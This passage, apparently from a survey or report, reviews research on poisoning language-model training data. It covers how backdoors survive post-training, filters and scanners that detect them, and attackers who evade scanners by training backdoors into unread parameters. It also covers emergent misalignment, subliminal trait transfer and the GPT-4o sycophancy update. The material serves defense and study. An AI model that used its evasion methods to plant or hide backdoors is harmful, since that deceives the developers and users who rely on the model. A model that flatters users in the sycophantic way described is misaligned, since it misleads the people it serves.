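The two teams' different measures of success don't explain the opposite trends. Counting the agent's backdoor as working if it succeeds at least once in 32 attempts exaggerates how often it works, but the success rate for single attempts still rose from 0.7% in the smallest model to 50.9% in the largest.

Hu and colleagues also used more post-training than Graf and colleagues, who only fine-tuned their models. Even so, success with the file path trigger in Hu and colleagues' largest agents rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after clean fine-tuning, and then barely changed. The amount of clean post-training therefore does not by itself determine how much of the poison's effect remains. Hu and colleagues think fine-tuning helped the backdoor to appear by teaching the model the format in which agents receive requests and write commands.

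A trigger might protect the poison, because clean post-training is unlikely to include the trigger and so doesn't teach the model a different response to it. The brand preference, by contrast, had no trigger and showed up in questions much like those in ordinary conversations. But a trigger can't be enough by itself, since the imitation conversations used the same triggers as the factual documents and left hardly any backdoor. A trigger also doesn't seem necessary. The advertisement for the invented textbook had no special trigger, and when Chaudhari and colleagues fine-tuned the model further on clean reasoning examples, the success rate only fell from 81% to 80%. But they had planted the advertisement during fine-tuning, so this doesn't show that an effect from pretraining would last as well.

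The variety of the poisoned data may also matter. Hu and colleagues had a language model write poison on 10,000 technical topics, while Graf and colleagues used only 40 handwritten questions and answers in each run. Assuming about 60 tokens each, these must have appeared roughly 20,000 times apiece to fill 0.1% of the largest model's corpus. A model could learn those exact sentences without forming a general preference that survives fine-tuning. But the imitation conversations also covered 10,000 topics, and their effect mostly vanished, so topic variety can't be the only factor.

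Hu and colleagues offer another explanation. They think the imitation conversations taught the model a way of responding, which later conversations could overwrite, while the factual documents taught it information that it treated as true. This fits their own results better than those of Graf and colleagues, who also tested text without the labels that marked it as questions and answers. In the largest model, the unlabelled text left no effect after fine-tuning, while the labelled versions left a small one. But each unlabelled text was still a question followed by an answer, so it didn't closely resemble the technical documents.

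The evidence best fits the idea that poison fades when other training contradicts it. Training on English answers to German questions removed a backdoor that produced German. In earlier experiments cited by Souly and colleagues, gibberish backdoors survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Safety training directly counters harmful compliance but has little to do with gibberish after a strange string. Similarly, a corpus contains plenty of text about well-known companies but none that contradicts an invented link between a file path and a command.

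Preference tuning provides weaker support. Chaudhari and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on pairs of good and bad mathematical reasoning, and its advertising rate fell from 60% to 51%. Its score on a mathematics test also fell, from 63.8% to 51.2%, so the tuning weakened useful reasoning as well as the planted behavior.

How model size affects these attacks remains unclear. The two experiments overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, where both effects were fairly weak after post-training. The brand preference might return in larger models, or greater size might strengthen attacks that use one kind of poison and weaken those that use the other. Testing this would require putting both kinds into the same models, with equally varied documents and the same post-training.

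### General damage depends on the share

Some attackers, such as the activists who feed broken code to crawlers, want to make the model worse at everything rather than plant a hidden behavior. For these attacks, the percentage of training data that is poisoned matters, because the model keeps learning the skills the attackers want to degrade from the clean data.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured it in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They added conversations in which the reply was gibberish or suddenly in French, and then tested the models on clean text. They define the damage, Δ, as the relative increase in perplexity compared with a model trained in the same way without poison. A Δ of 0.05 means that perplexity is 5% higher. Their results roughly follow a power law:

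Δ ≈ Cε^a

Here ε is the poison rate, the share of training tokens that are poisoned. It is unrelated to the ε used in differential privacy. C and a are fitted to the results, and a determines how quickly the damage grows with the poison rate. Raising the poison rate tenfold multiplies the damage by ten if a is 1, but only by about three if a is 0.5.

The fitted value of a changed with the size of the model and during training, so developers can't use one figure for every model. It was also usually not a whole number, although a simple argument predicts that a should be 2. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the loss, and near the minimum the loss is almost flat, like the bottom of a bowl. If a little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, the loss on clean text should therefore rise in proportion to ε².

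Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a must be a whole number under these smooth conditions, and then look for a way to break those conditions. Their explanation for fractional exponents involves rare examples that carry a lot of information. A training method that ignores extreme values keeps out some poison but also loses some of the information in those examples. The best compromise depends on the amount of poison, which can produce a fractional exponent.

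They worked this out exactly for a simplified statistical model, where the answer also depends on the amount of data per feature the model has to learn. When data is scarce, a single poisoned example can ruin the few features it touches. When data is plentiful, a little poison reaches every feature, but clean examples outweigh it. In one case, a is 0.5 when data is scarce and 1 when it is plentiful. It is still a hypothesis that language models behave this way for the same reason, and Halder and colleagues support it with measurements from one small model.

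The power law helps explain why a developer may not notice a backdoor from a model's general test scores. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. If the exponent a were 1, they would cause about one six-hundredth of the general damage that 0.1% poison causes. This is only an illustration, because Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than most backdoor research and warn that the law may not hold at very low rates.

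Saboteurs who need to poison a fixed share of a corpus, rather than a fixed number of tokens, face a harder task as the corpus grows. To make up 1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus, they would need to get 100 billion poisoned tokens through data cleaning, and twice as many if the corpus doubled.

### What remains unknown about the largest models

Researchers haven't published tests like these on frontier models, the most capable ones available. Souly and colleagues trained their largest from-scratch model on 260 billion tokens. Claude Opus 5 was trained on more than ten trillion tokens of text, nearly 40 times as many. If 250 documents were still enough at that scale, they would be about 0.000004% of the data.

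The same 250 documents might not be enough to poison a model trained on a much larger corpus, because they would be spread more thinly. The largest model in the experiments was trained on about one poisoned document per billion tokens. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, the 250 documents would be about 40 billion tokens apart. Training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, so a model might forget part of it between one poisoned document and the next. There was no sign of this in the experiments, which went up to 13 billion parameters but didn't include such long gaps.

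Many developers also train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. A model with eight billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has a ratio of nearly 1,900. Souly and colleagues tested ratios only up to about 40, and went that high only with their two smaller model sizes. Developers may also finish pretraining with a stage of carefully chosen data, as the Olmo 3 team did. Hu and colleagues note that the effect of this stage on poison is unknown.

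Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, because with 0.1% poisoned data, attacks were more successful on larger models in every setting they tried. However, their largest model had only 4 billion parameters, and the planted brand preference faded more in larger models. They also planted a single fixed command. They don't know whether a backdoor would last if the model had to learn something more complicated, such as adding a different hidden flaw to each program it writes.

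These results therefore don't show that anyone with 250 web pages can take control of a frontier model, or that such a model is safe because its corpus is huge. A company could measure part of the risk by adding a few hundred documents with a harmless trigger to one of its own large training runs, but it would then have to decide whether to release an expensive model with a backdoor it had planted.

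## Filtering out poison and testing for backdoors

Nobody knows how many poisoned examples would compromise a given model, so developers try to remove them before training, limit their effect during training, or search the trained model for a backdoor. Provenance checks reduce the amount of text that needs these defenses, but even a trusted supplier can pass on poisoned data.

### Filters that look for unusual examples

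An anomaly filter learns what most of a dataset looks like and scores each example by how much it differs from that. The developer then removes the highest-scoring examples. This takes fairly little compute because it doesn't require training the main model first, but it relies on poisoned examples being rare and looking different from the rest.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested this assumption in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. Their attacker is a user who contributes chats to a fine-tuning dataset and wants the finished model to reveal questions that other users contributed. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones, all about mathematics. They ran each of three anomaly filters on the questions alone, the answers alone and both together, and had a language model judge each complete pair, for ten settings in total.

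They measured each setting by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best setting, the CVDD filter applied to the answers, had a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388, for an F1 score of 0.378. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. The filter flagged about 100 examples, fewer than 40 of them poisoned, and left about 60 poisoned examples in the dataset. That is still enough for an attack, since in a separate run with 50 poisoned examples, one model revealed other users' questions almost word for word at more than three times the normal rate.

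Flagging every example would have given an F1 of 0.038, because recall would be perfect and precision about 2%. Only two of the ten settings clearly beat that, and five found no poison. Furukawa and Oprea also set the anomaly filters to flag 2% of the data because they knew that about 2% was poisoned, which a real developer wouldn't know.

The language model judge scored 0.024. It checked whether each pair was relevant, safe and responsive, and the poisoned pairs met all three criteria because they were ordinary mathematics. The harm came from a pattern across many pairs, which a judge that reads them one at a time can't detect.

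### Removing copies and rewriting text

Removing duplicate documents may not stop an attacker who posts the same text thousands of times. When Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicate documents to their test of planted comments, just as many comments survived, because a short comment under 250 different articles produces 250 different documents. Developers can also look for repeated passages within documents, but an attacker can use a language model to word each comment differently.

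Rewriting the corpus with another model takes far more compute, since the developer has to generate about as much text as it trains on. As described earlier, rewriting removes most gibberish but keeps most plain false claims, because a good rewrite preserves meaning, which is the harmful part of a false claim.

#### Phantom Transfer

An attack can also survive rewriting when the text makes no false claim. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 everyday requests briefly. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, and every answer in which a language model detected any favor toward it. The remaining examples, such as a conversion of 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, looked like a dataset for teaching short answers.

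Other models trained on these answers still picked up the preference. The attack success rate here is the share of 50 questions about the model's favorite things that the model answered by naming the target. Models trained on unbiased short answers scored close to zero. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after two treatments of the poisoned data.

| Target | Random 10% of examples removed | Every answer paraphrased by another model |
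|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% |

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defenses. Filters based on word frequencies or a language model's judgment caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the model had a full description of the attack, and they flagged clean data at similar rates. The same kinds of filter caught every example of an older backdoor triggered by an unusual word. Even a classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped the attack for only one of the four targets.

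It is less clear who could carry out such an attack. In the main experiments, every training example came from the biased teacher, and success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, which is also 40% poisoned. A stranger who posts comments could never reach such a share, but a company that sells ready-made training data could, and so could the publisher of a model that others use to write or rewrite their data. The hospital may be exposed to this second kind of attacker if it has a language model edit all 50,000 messages, although Draganov and colleagues tested short general answers, not medical ones.

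### Looking for what poisoned examples share

Poisoned examples may each look ordinary, but a few of them can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, so they probably have something in common. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to filter datasets of images paired with text.

TraceGuard uses existing image and text models to take six measurements of each image-caption pair. Three of these are whether pictures that look alike also have similar captions, how often a phrase from the caption occurs in the whole dataset, and whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit better with those of similar pictures. If an attacker has added the same phrase to pictures of dogs, bridges and soup, several of the six measurements will be unusual for those pairs. TraceGuard combines the measurements into five rankings, counts how many of them place a pair in the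 top 10%, and looks for a group of pairs on which the rankings agree. The size of that group determines how much it removes, so the developer doesn't need to know the poison rate.

Over 19 attack setups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. Among the other filters tested, the one that removed the next-largest share of poison removed 46.9% of it and 23.0% of the clean data. Attacks on models trained on data filtered by TraceGuard succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 setups.

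Removing most of the poison doesn't always stop an attack. In one setup, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the attack still worked 94% of the time, as often as before. One would expect this if an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, since an attacker who needs 250 documents and plants 2,500 can lose 90% of them and still succeed.

TraceGuard has other weaknesses that matter for large corpora. With one attack, it missed the poison at every tested rate below 5%, while the backdoor experiments described earlier needed far less than 1%. When Li and colleagues gave it datasets with no poison, it removed 5–10% of the data from single-source datasets and 20% from a mixed one. An attacker who knew the method and varied the wording reduced its recall to 13% in one case, though some disguises also made the attack much weaker. The method compares pictures with words, so the hospital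 can't use it on text messages in its current form.

### Voting among separately trained models

Filters give no guarantee, because a new kind of poison may get past them. Partition-and-vote defenses do give one, and it holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. They work as follows:

1. A fixed rule, such as a hash of each example, assigns every example to one of 1,000 parts. Adding an example doesn't move any of the others.
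2. The developer trains 1,000 models, each on one part only.
3. All the models answer each question, and the most common answer wins.

Each added example ends up in one part, so it can change at most one model's vote. Suppose 620 models classify a message as urgent, 300 as routine and 80 as spam. Every vote that moves from "urgent" to "routine" reduces the lead by two. After 159 such changes "urgent" still wins, 461 to 459, and the 160th produces a tie, so fewer than 160 poisoned examples can't change this answer. In general, with *a* votes for the winner and *b* for the runner-up, an attacker can't change the answer by adding fewer than (*a* − *b*) ÷ 2 examples.

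This limit depends on how the models vote on each question. If they split 510 to 490, the answer is safe against at most nine added examples. Altering an existing example can also change its hash and move it to another part, which affects two models. With 620 votes to 300, the answer is therefore safe only if fewer than 80 examples are altered.

The method is impractical for large language models, mainly because each model trains on so little data. Splitting a corpus of ten trillion tokens among 1,000 models leaves each with ten billion, which at 20 tokens per parameter suits a model with only 500 million parameters. The developer also has to store 1,000 models and run all of them for every answer. Voting also works poorly on free text. Two models may agree that a patient should call the clinic but word it differently, so hardly any two answers match. The models could vote on one token at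 a time, but a 200-token reply would need 200 votes, and its guarantee would be only as strong as the vote with the narrowest margin.

Fine-tuning 1,000 copies of one pretrained model would take less compute, but the guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning data. If the pretrained model has a backdoor, all 1,000 copies will have it too. The hospital would also have only 50 messages to fine-tune each copy.

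The hospital could still use voting for a narrower task, such as deciding which messages a nurse should see first. It could train 50 small classifiers on 1,000 messages each, with all of a patient's messages going to the same classifier. A patient who floods the dataset with 500 messages could then change only one vote. If the classifiers voted 41 to 9, at least 16 patient accounts would have to work together to change the result. The contractor could still change it alone, because the contractor handles the data for every classifier.

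### Why ordinary benchmarks miss backdoors

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, so it shows a backdoor's effect only if one of the questions contains the trigger. Adding random phrases to the questions doesn't help much, because a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens allows nearly 120 trillion three-token triggers. Trying them all at a thousand per second would take almost 3,800 years.

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On average over four standard benchmarks, these models scored within about 2.5% of their clean counterparts. But scores on one benchmark, which tests truthfulness, shifted by up to 10%, falling in models with a backdoor that stops them refusing and rising in those with a backdoor that makes them speak negatively. Hughes and colleagues suggest watching for such shifts. However, they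 measured them against a copy of each model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, and someone checking a downloaded model doesn't have that copy.

Questioning a model directly also works poorly on backdoors. Draganov and colleagues asked models about their preferences and had another model judge whether something was wrong. The judge flagged a problem in 100% of tests on models with a constant preference for Reagan, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. The method worked much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

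### Searching a finished model for triggers

Several scanners published in 2026 avoid guessing at random. Microsoft's, described by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, makes use of the fact that models tend to memorize the examples that planted a backdoor. It has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. A backdoored model often writes out some of its poisoned training examples, trigger included.
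2. It searches these outputs for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer.
4. It takes the ten strongest candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

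The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The scanner also requires no training data, and only its last step may require knowledge of what the backdoor does. For that step, Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score that detects a fixed reply and another that counts security flaws in code. The hospital would probably have to write its own score to find a backdoor that recommends a pharmacy.

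The method depends on the model leaking its trigger, which is less likely if the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor, and using that text as a prompt would not have activated it. This test covered only the leaking step of Microsoft's scanner, with a single setting. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's service. It recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defense.

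#### Comparing a model with its original

Someone who has both a fine-tuned model and the model it started from can examine how the parameters changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measures how strongly these changes act on each token in the vocabulary. Clean fine-tuning also changes how the model handles many tokens, so the method compares the result with at least five clean fine-tunes and picks the token that stands out most, all without running the suspect model.

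*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) uses a script to turn the parameter changes from fine-tuning into a one-page list of the tokens they affect most. A language model then reads the list along with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The description matters because a company may have asked for a change that looks suspicious. When the change was described as intended, the language model flagged only 1 of 47 backdoored models.

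In a simpler comparison, Bulut ran the original and the fine-tuned model on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that had become more likely. The backdoor changed these probabilities even though no task contained the trigger. The reader flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models from this list, compared with 40 from the page about parameters. The difference was larger for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers often train instead of changing the whole model. The reader flagged 41 of 48 backdoored adapters from the outputs and none from the parameters.

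#### Testing through the model's answers

Hughes and colleagues searched for triggers by inserting each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts and ranking the tokens by how often they produced the harmful behavior. The search requires about 3.6 million answers for each model, and the defender has to know which behavior to look for. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests, but the researchers had put it on the list of candidates themselves. Some models misbehaved after almost any odd token. In one, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as a trigger, so a high score was weak evidence that a token was the planted one. Methods that build a trigger step by step, guided by what makes the harmful output more likely, never found the planted trigger.

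*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that needs only the model's answers. The method feeds each answer back in as the next prompt, so that the conversation drifts and may happen to include a trigger.

| Method | What the defender needs | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | 36 of 41 models with a fixed output; 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
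| Parameter page by Bulut | The original model and clean fine-tunes | 40 of 47 fully fine-tuned models; 0 of 48 adapters | 7 of 320 clean models |
| Parameter ranking by Khilar | The original model and at least five clean fine-tunes | A word from the trigger in 14 of 14 backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models in one test |
| Token list by Hughes and colleagues | The model, a known harm and a list that includes the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests | No fixed rate; depends on the model |
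| Output-to-input loops | Only the model's answers | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds on clean models |

These rates aren't directly comparable. The loop's 2.16% is for a single round, and a defender can run many. If the rounds were independent, 100 of them would find a trigger in about 89% of backdoored models but also raise a false alarm on about 16% of clean ones. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. Bulut's rate comes from many more clean models, but they were all versions of one model with 270 million parameters.

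When backdoors are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a website hosts 100,000 models and 100 of them have a backdoor. At Bulut's rates, a scan would flag 85 of those and almost 2,200 clean ones, so about one alarm in 27 would be real. A hospital checking a single model can investigate an alarm or choose another model, but the website's staff would have more than 2,000 alarms to examine.

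#### Attackers who know the scanner

Most of these tests used attackers who weren't trying to avoid the scanner, but Khilar also tested some who were. One trained the backdoor only into parameters that the scanner doesn't read and filled the ones it does read with harmless changes. The scanner then found none of 16 triggers, and the backdoor worked perfectly in half of those models. Another added Khilar's measurement to the training as a penalty, which reduced the detections to zero without weakening the backdoor or lowering the model's accuracy on normal questions.

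Khilar also cites proofs that an attacker can give certain kinds of neural network a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the parameters. These proofs assume that the attacker sets the parameters directly, as a dishonest publisher could. Someone who can only poison the training data must rely on ordinary training to plant the backdoor, and Khilar cites an argument that any backdoor planted this way can be reconstructed from the parameters. Khilar's first results fit that argument. The successful evasions don't refute it, since the models trained with the penalty still contained traces of the trigger, but they show that a backdoor can be detectable in principle and still be missed if the available scanner searches in the wrong place.

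According to *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, defending against a good backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows what the attacker wants. Models contain many harmless rules that work like triggers, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt asks for it, so a blind search would produce many false alarms. Microsoft's scanner found most triggers without being given the target, which counts against the strongest version of this claim. But its final step measured two known kinds of harm, and knowing which harm to look for makes the search much easier. The fixed replies it found are also the easiest kind to notice.

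### A layered plan for the hospital

The hospital can name at least one such harm, a draft that steers patients to a particular business. It also has the base model, the original messages and a good idea of which words an attacker might use as triggers.

| Step | What it should catch | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Use at most 20 messages from any one patient | One account flooding the dataset | Many accounts; the contractor |
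| Compare edited replies with the originals, and have a nurse read the 500 most unusual pairs | Added names of pharmacies, clinics or drugs | A slight change of tone across thousands of replies |
| Scan the base model before fine-tuning it | A fixed trigger with a fixed reply | A topic used as a trigger; a backdoor built to evade scanners |
| Compare the base and fine-tuned models on ordinary messages | Names that fine-tuning made more likely | Anything already in the base model |
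| Test the assistant with every drug name | The contractor's pharmacy backdoor | A trigger that combines a drug with something else |

Limiting each patient to 20 messages keeps any one patient's share of the dataset to at most 0.04%. Reading 500 unusual pairs at a minute each takes a little over eight hours. The nurse should decide which pairs to remove, because a filter will also rank frightened, rambling messages as unusual, and the assistant needs to learn from those.

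The drug test is a version of the token list that probably includes the trigger. If the clinic prescribes 1,000 drugs, the hospital can insert each name into 20 ordinary messages and have a program count the businesses named in the 20,000 drafts. A backdoor that works half the time would put the same pharmacy into about ten of the 20 drafts for one drug and into few or none of the drafts for other drugs. Running the test on the base model as well would show whether the problem came from fine-tuning. If the hospital finds a backdoor, the safest response is to correct the data and fine-tune again from a clean base model, since removing what a model has already learned is harder.

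A deployed agent should have only the permissions its task requires, so that a backdoor nobody found can do less damage.

The plan is weakest against the base model's publisher, who could set the parameters directly and test the result against every public scanner before releasing it. It would also do little about a bias that the editing model passes on through thousands of harmless-looking replies. The hospital could look for such a bias by fine-tuning a second model on a few thousand hand-edited messages and comparing the two models' drafts.

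None of these steps would help the man with chest pain, because nobody poisoned the data in his case.

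## Testing how training data changes behavior

To find harm that nobody planted, such as the bad advice to the man with chest pain, the hospital has to compare the model's answers before and after fine-tuning. The comparison has to cover more than medicine, because training on one subject can change a model's behavior on others.

### Insecure code and harmful answers on other subjects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests paired with replies that contained insecure code. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the replies didn't mention that it was insecure. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways that its developers didn't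 intend and would object to.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One answered the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but had the user give a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned. Since the teaching dataset contained the same flawed code, the code alone can't explain the effect. They suggested that the implied intention matters, because giving a teacher a flawed example is consistent with being helpful, while hiding the same flaw in a stranger's program isn't.

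*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later found some misalignment in models trained on the teaching control data. These GPT-4.1 models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when a note about preparing class materials surrounded the same questions. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

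#### How common it is

Betley and colleagues' best-known figure for GPT-4o, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions they picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions Betley's team had fixed in advance. They reproduced the misalignment in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code and compared the two versions of each on 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned in both training runs.

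Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment among eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The choice of data probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. Of their 13 datasets, insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, while incorrect financial advice produced misaligned answers 18% of the time. Size doesn't reliably predict the effect of insecure code either, since *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Betley and colleagues saw one of their strongest effects in a model with 32 billion parameters.

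Medical data deserves particular care. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became more misaligned on their test. This is partly unsurprising because the test includes questions about harm and human safety. The hospital's replies were correct when nurses wrote them, so its assistant won't necessarily become more misaligned, but the result is a good reason to remove replies that contain mistakes.

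Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. One explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and fine-tuning on harmful replies strengthens a malicious one. The original model also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) partly predicted which questions would get misaligned answers after fine-tuning by using the original model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the whole phenomenon. It reports that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, and suggests that other published results may depend on similar accidents.

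#### Remedies that can hide the problem

Stopping training early often helps prevent misalignment. In seven training runs where insecure code caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93% of the task on average before the misalignment appeared. In five of the seven, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Lowering GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding skill. Early stopping didn't work as well for the medical data, where misalignment appeared long before the models had learned the task.

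Other remedies can make a model look safer than it is. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The result was similar when the training data was 20% insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversations. Less than 0.4% of answers to standard questions were misaligned, compared with 22.3% when the model had to put its answer into a code template.

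Following the insecure code with fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful conversations worked better, leaving a rate of 0.41% with the template. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behavior, so that the model is less likely to generalize from it. This usually reduced misalignment on standard questions, but using the same instruction later could bring it back. In some models, a harmless instruction with similar wording, or even one with the opposite meaning, could also bring it back.

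### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A programmer who read the insecure code could have spotted the flaws. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the data gives a reader nothing to spot. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love an animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
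2. They deleted any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They asked the student about its favorite animal.

In one test with wolves, the share of answers naming the animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the shared starting model. Let δ be the small change in parameters that would turn the starting model into the teacher, and let J describe how the model's number predictions respond to small parameter changes. The teacher's predictions then differ from the starting model's by about Jδ. If the student starts from the same parameters and training minimizes the squared difference from the teacher's predictions, its first step and the overlap of that step with δ are:

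step = η JᵀJδ

δ · step = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

Here η is the learning rate. The overlap can't be negative, so learning the teacher's numbers never moves the student away from the teacher overall, and usually moves it closer. The same movement can also transfer other things that δ changed, including the favorite animal. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so training on the same numbers may move it in an unrelated direction.

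Tests across models mostly support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between an OLMo and a Qwen model in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested far more combinations with smaller models and found some transfer. They counted a student as showing transfer if it preferred the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

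| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting model therefore makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. The Phantom Transfer attack described earlier exploits a similar effect and also works across model families.

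It is less clear what in the numbers carries the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work traced most of the transfer to a few tokens where teachers with different traits would make different predictions. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers eliminated the effect in the original experiments. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that were equally frequent, 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. Shuffling a dataset is therefore not a dependable defense.

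Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It depended on the size of the adapter (LoRA is a common kind) and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on a context like the one used in training, and the wolf preference fell to 12.9% when they left out the instruction that preceded every training example. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all of a small model's parameters, so the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is too strong.

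A language model that edits the hospital's messages could therefore pass habits on to the assistant without any attacker, especially if the two models share a base model. The preferences in these experiments were harmless and the researchers chose them on purpose, so the size of the risk from ordinary editing is unknown.

### When user approval becomes training data

People's ratings can also change a model, even when each rating is honest. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

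OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, combining scores for qualities such as whether each answer is correct, safe and helpful. One update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes had each looked beneficial, but together they probably weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

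Changing how much quality and approval count can change which of two answers scores higher, even if the answers stay the same. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 90% of the total and approval for 10%, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If quality and approval count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65.

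OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured flattery. A small group of users also tried the update and liked it. That trial couldn't expose this problem because it relied largely on the same kind of user approval that had helped cause the flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery and let concerns about behavior block a release even when the numbers are good.

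The hospital could make the same mistake by training on patients' ratings. A patient who hears that a pain is nothing to worry about may give a high rating before anyone knows whether that is true.

### Harmless data and refusals

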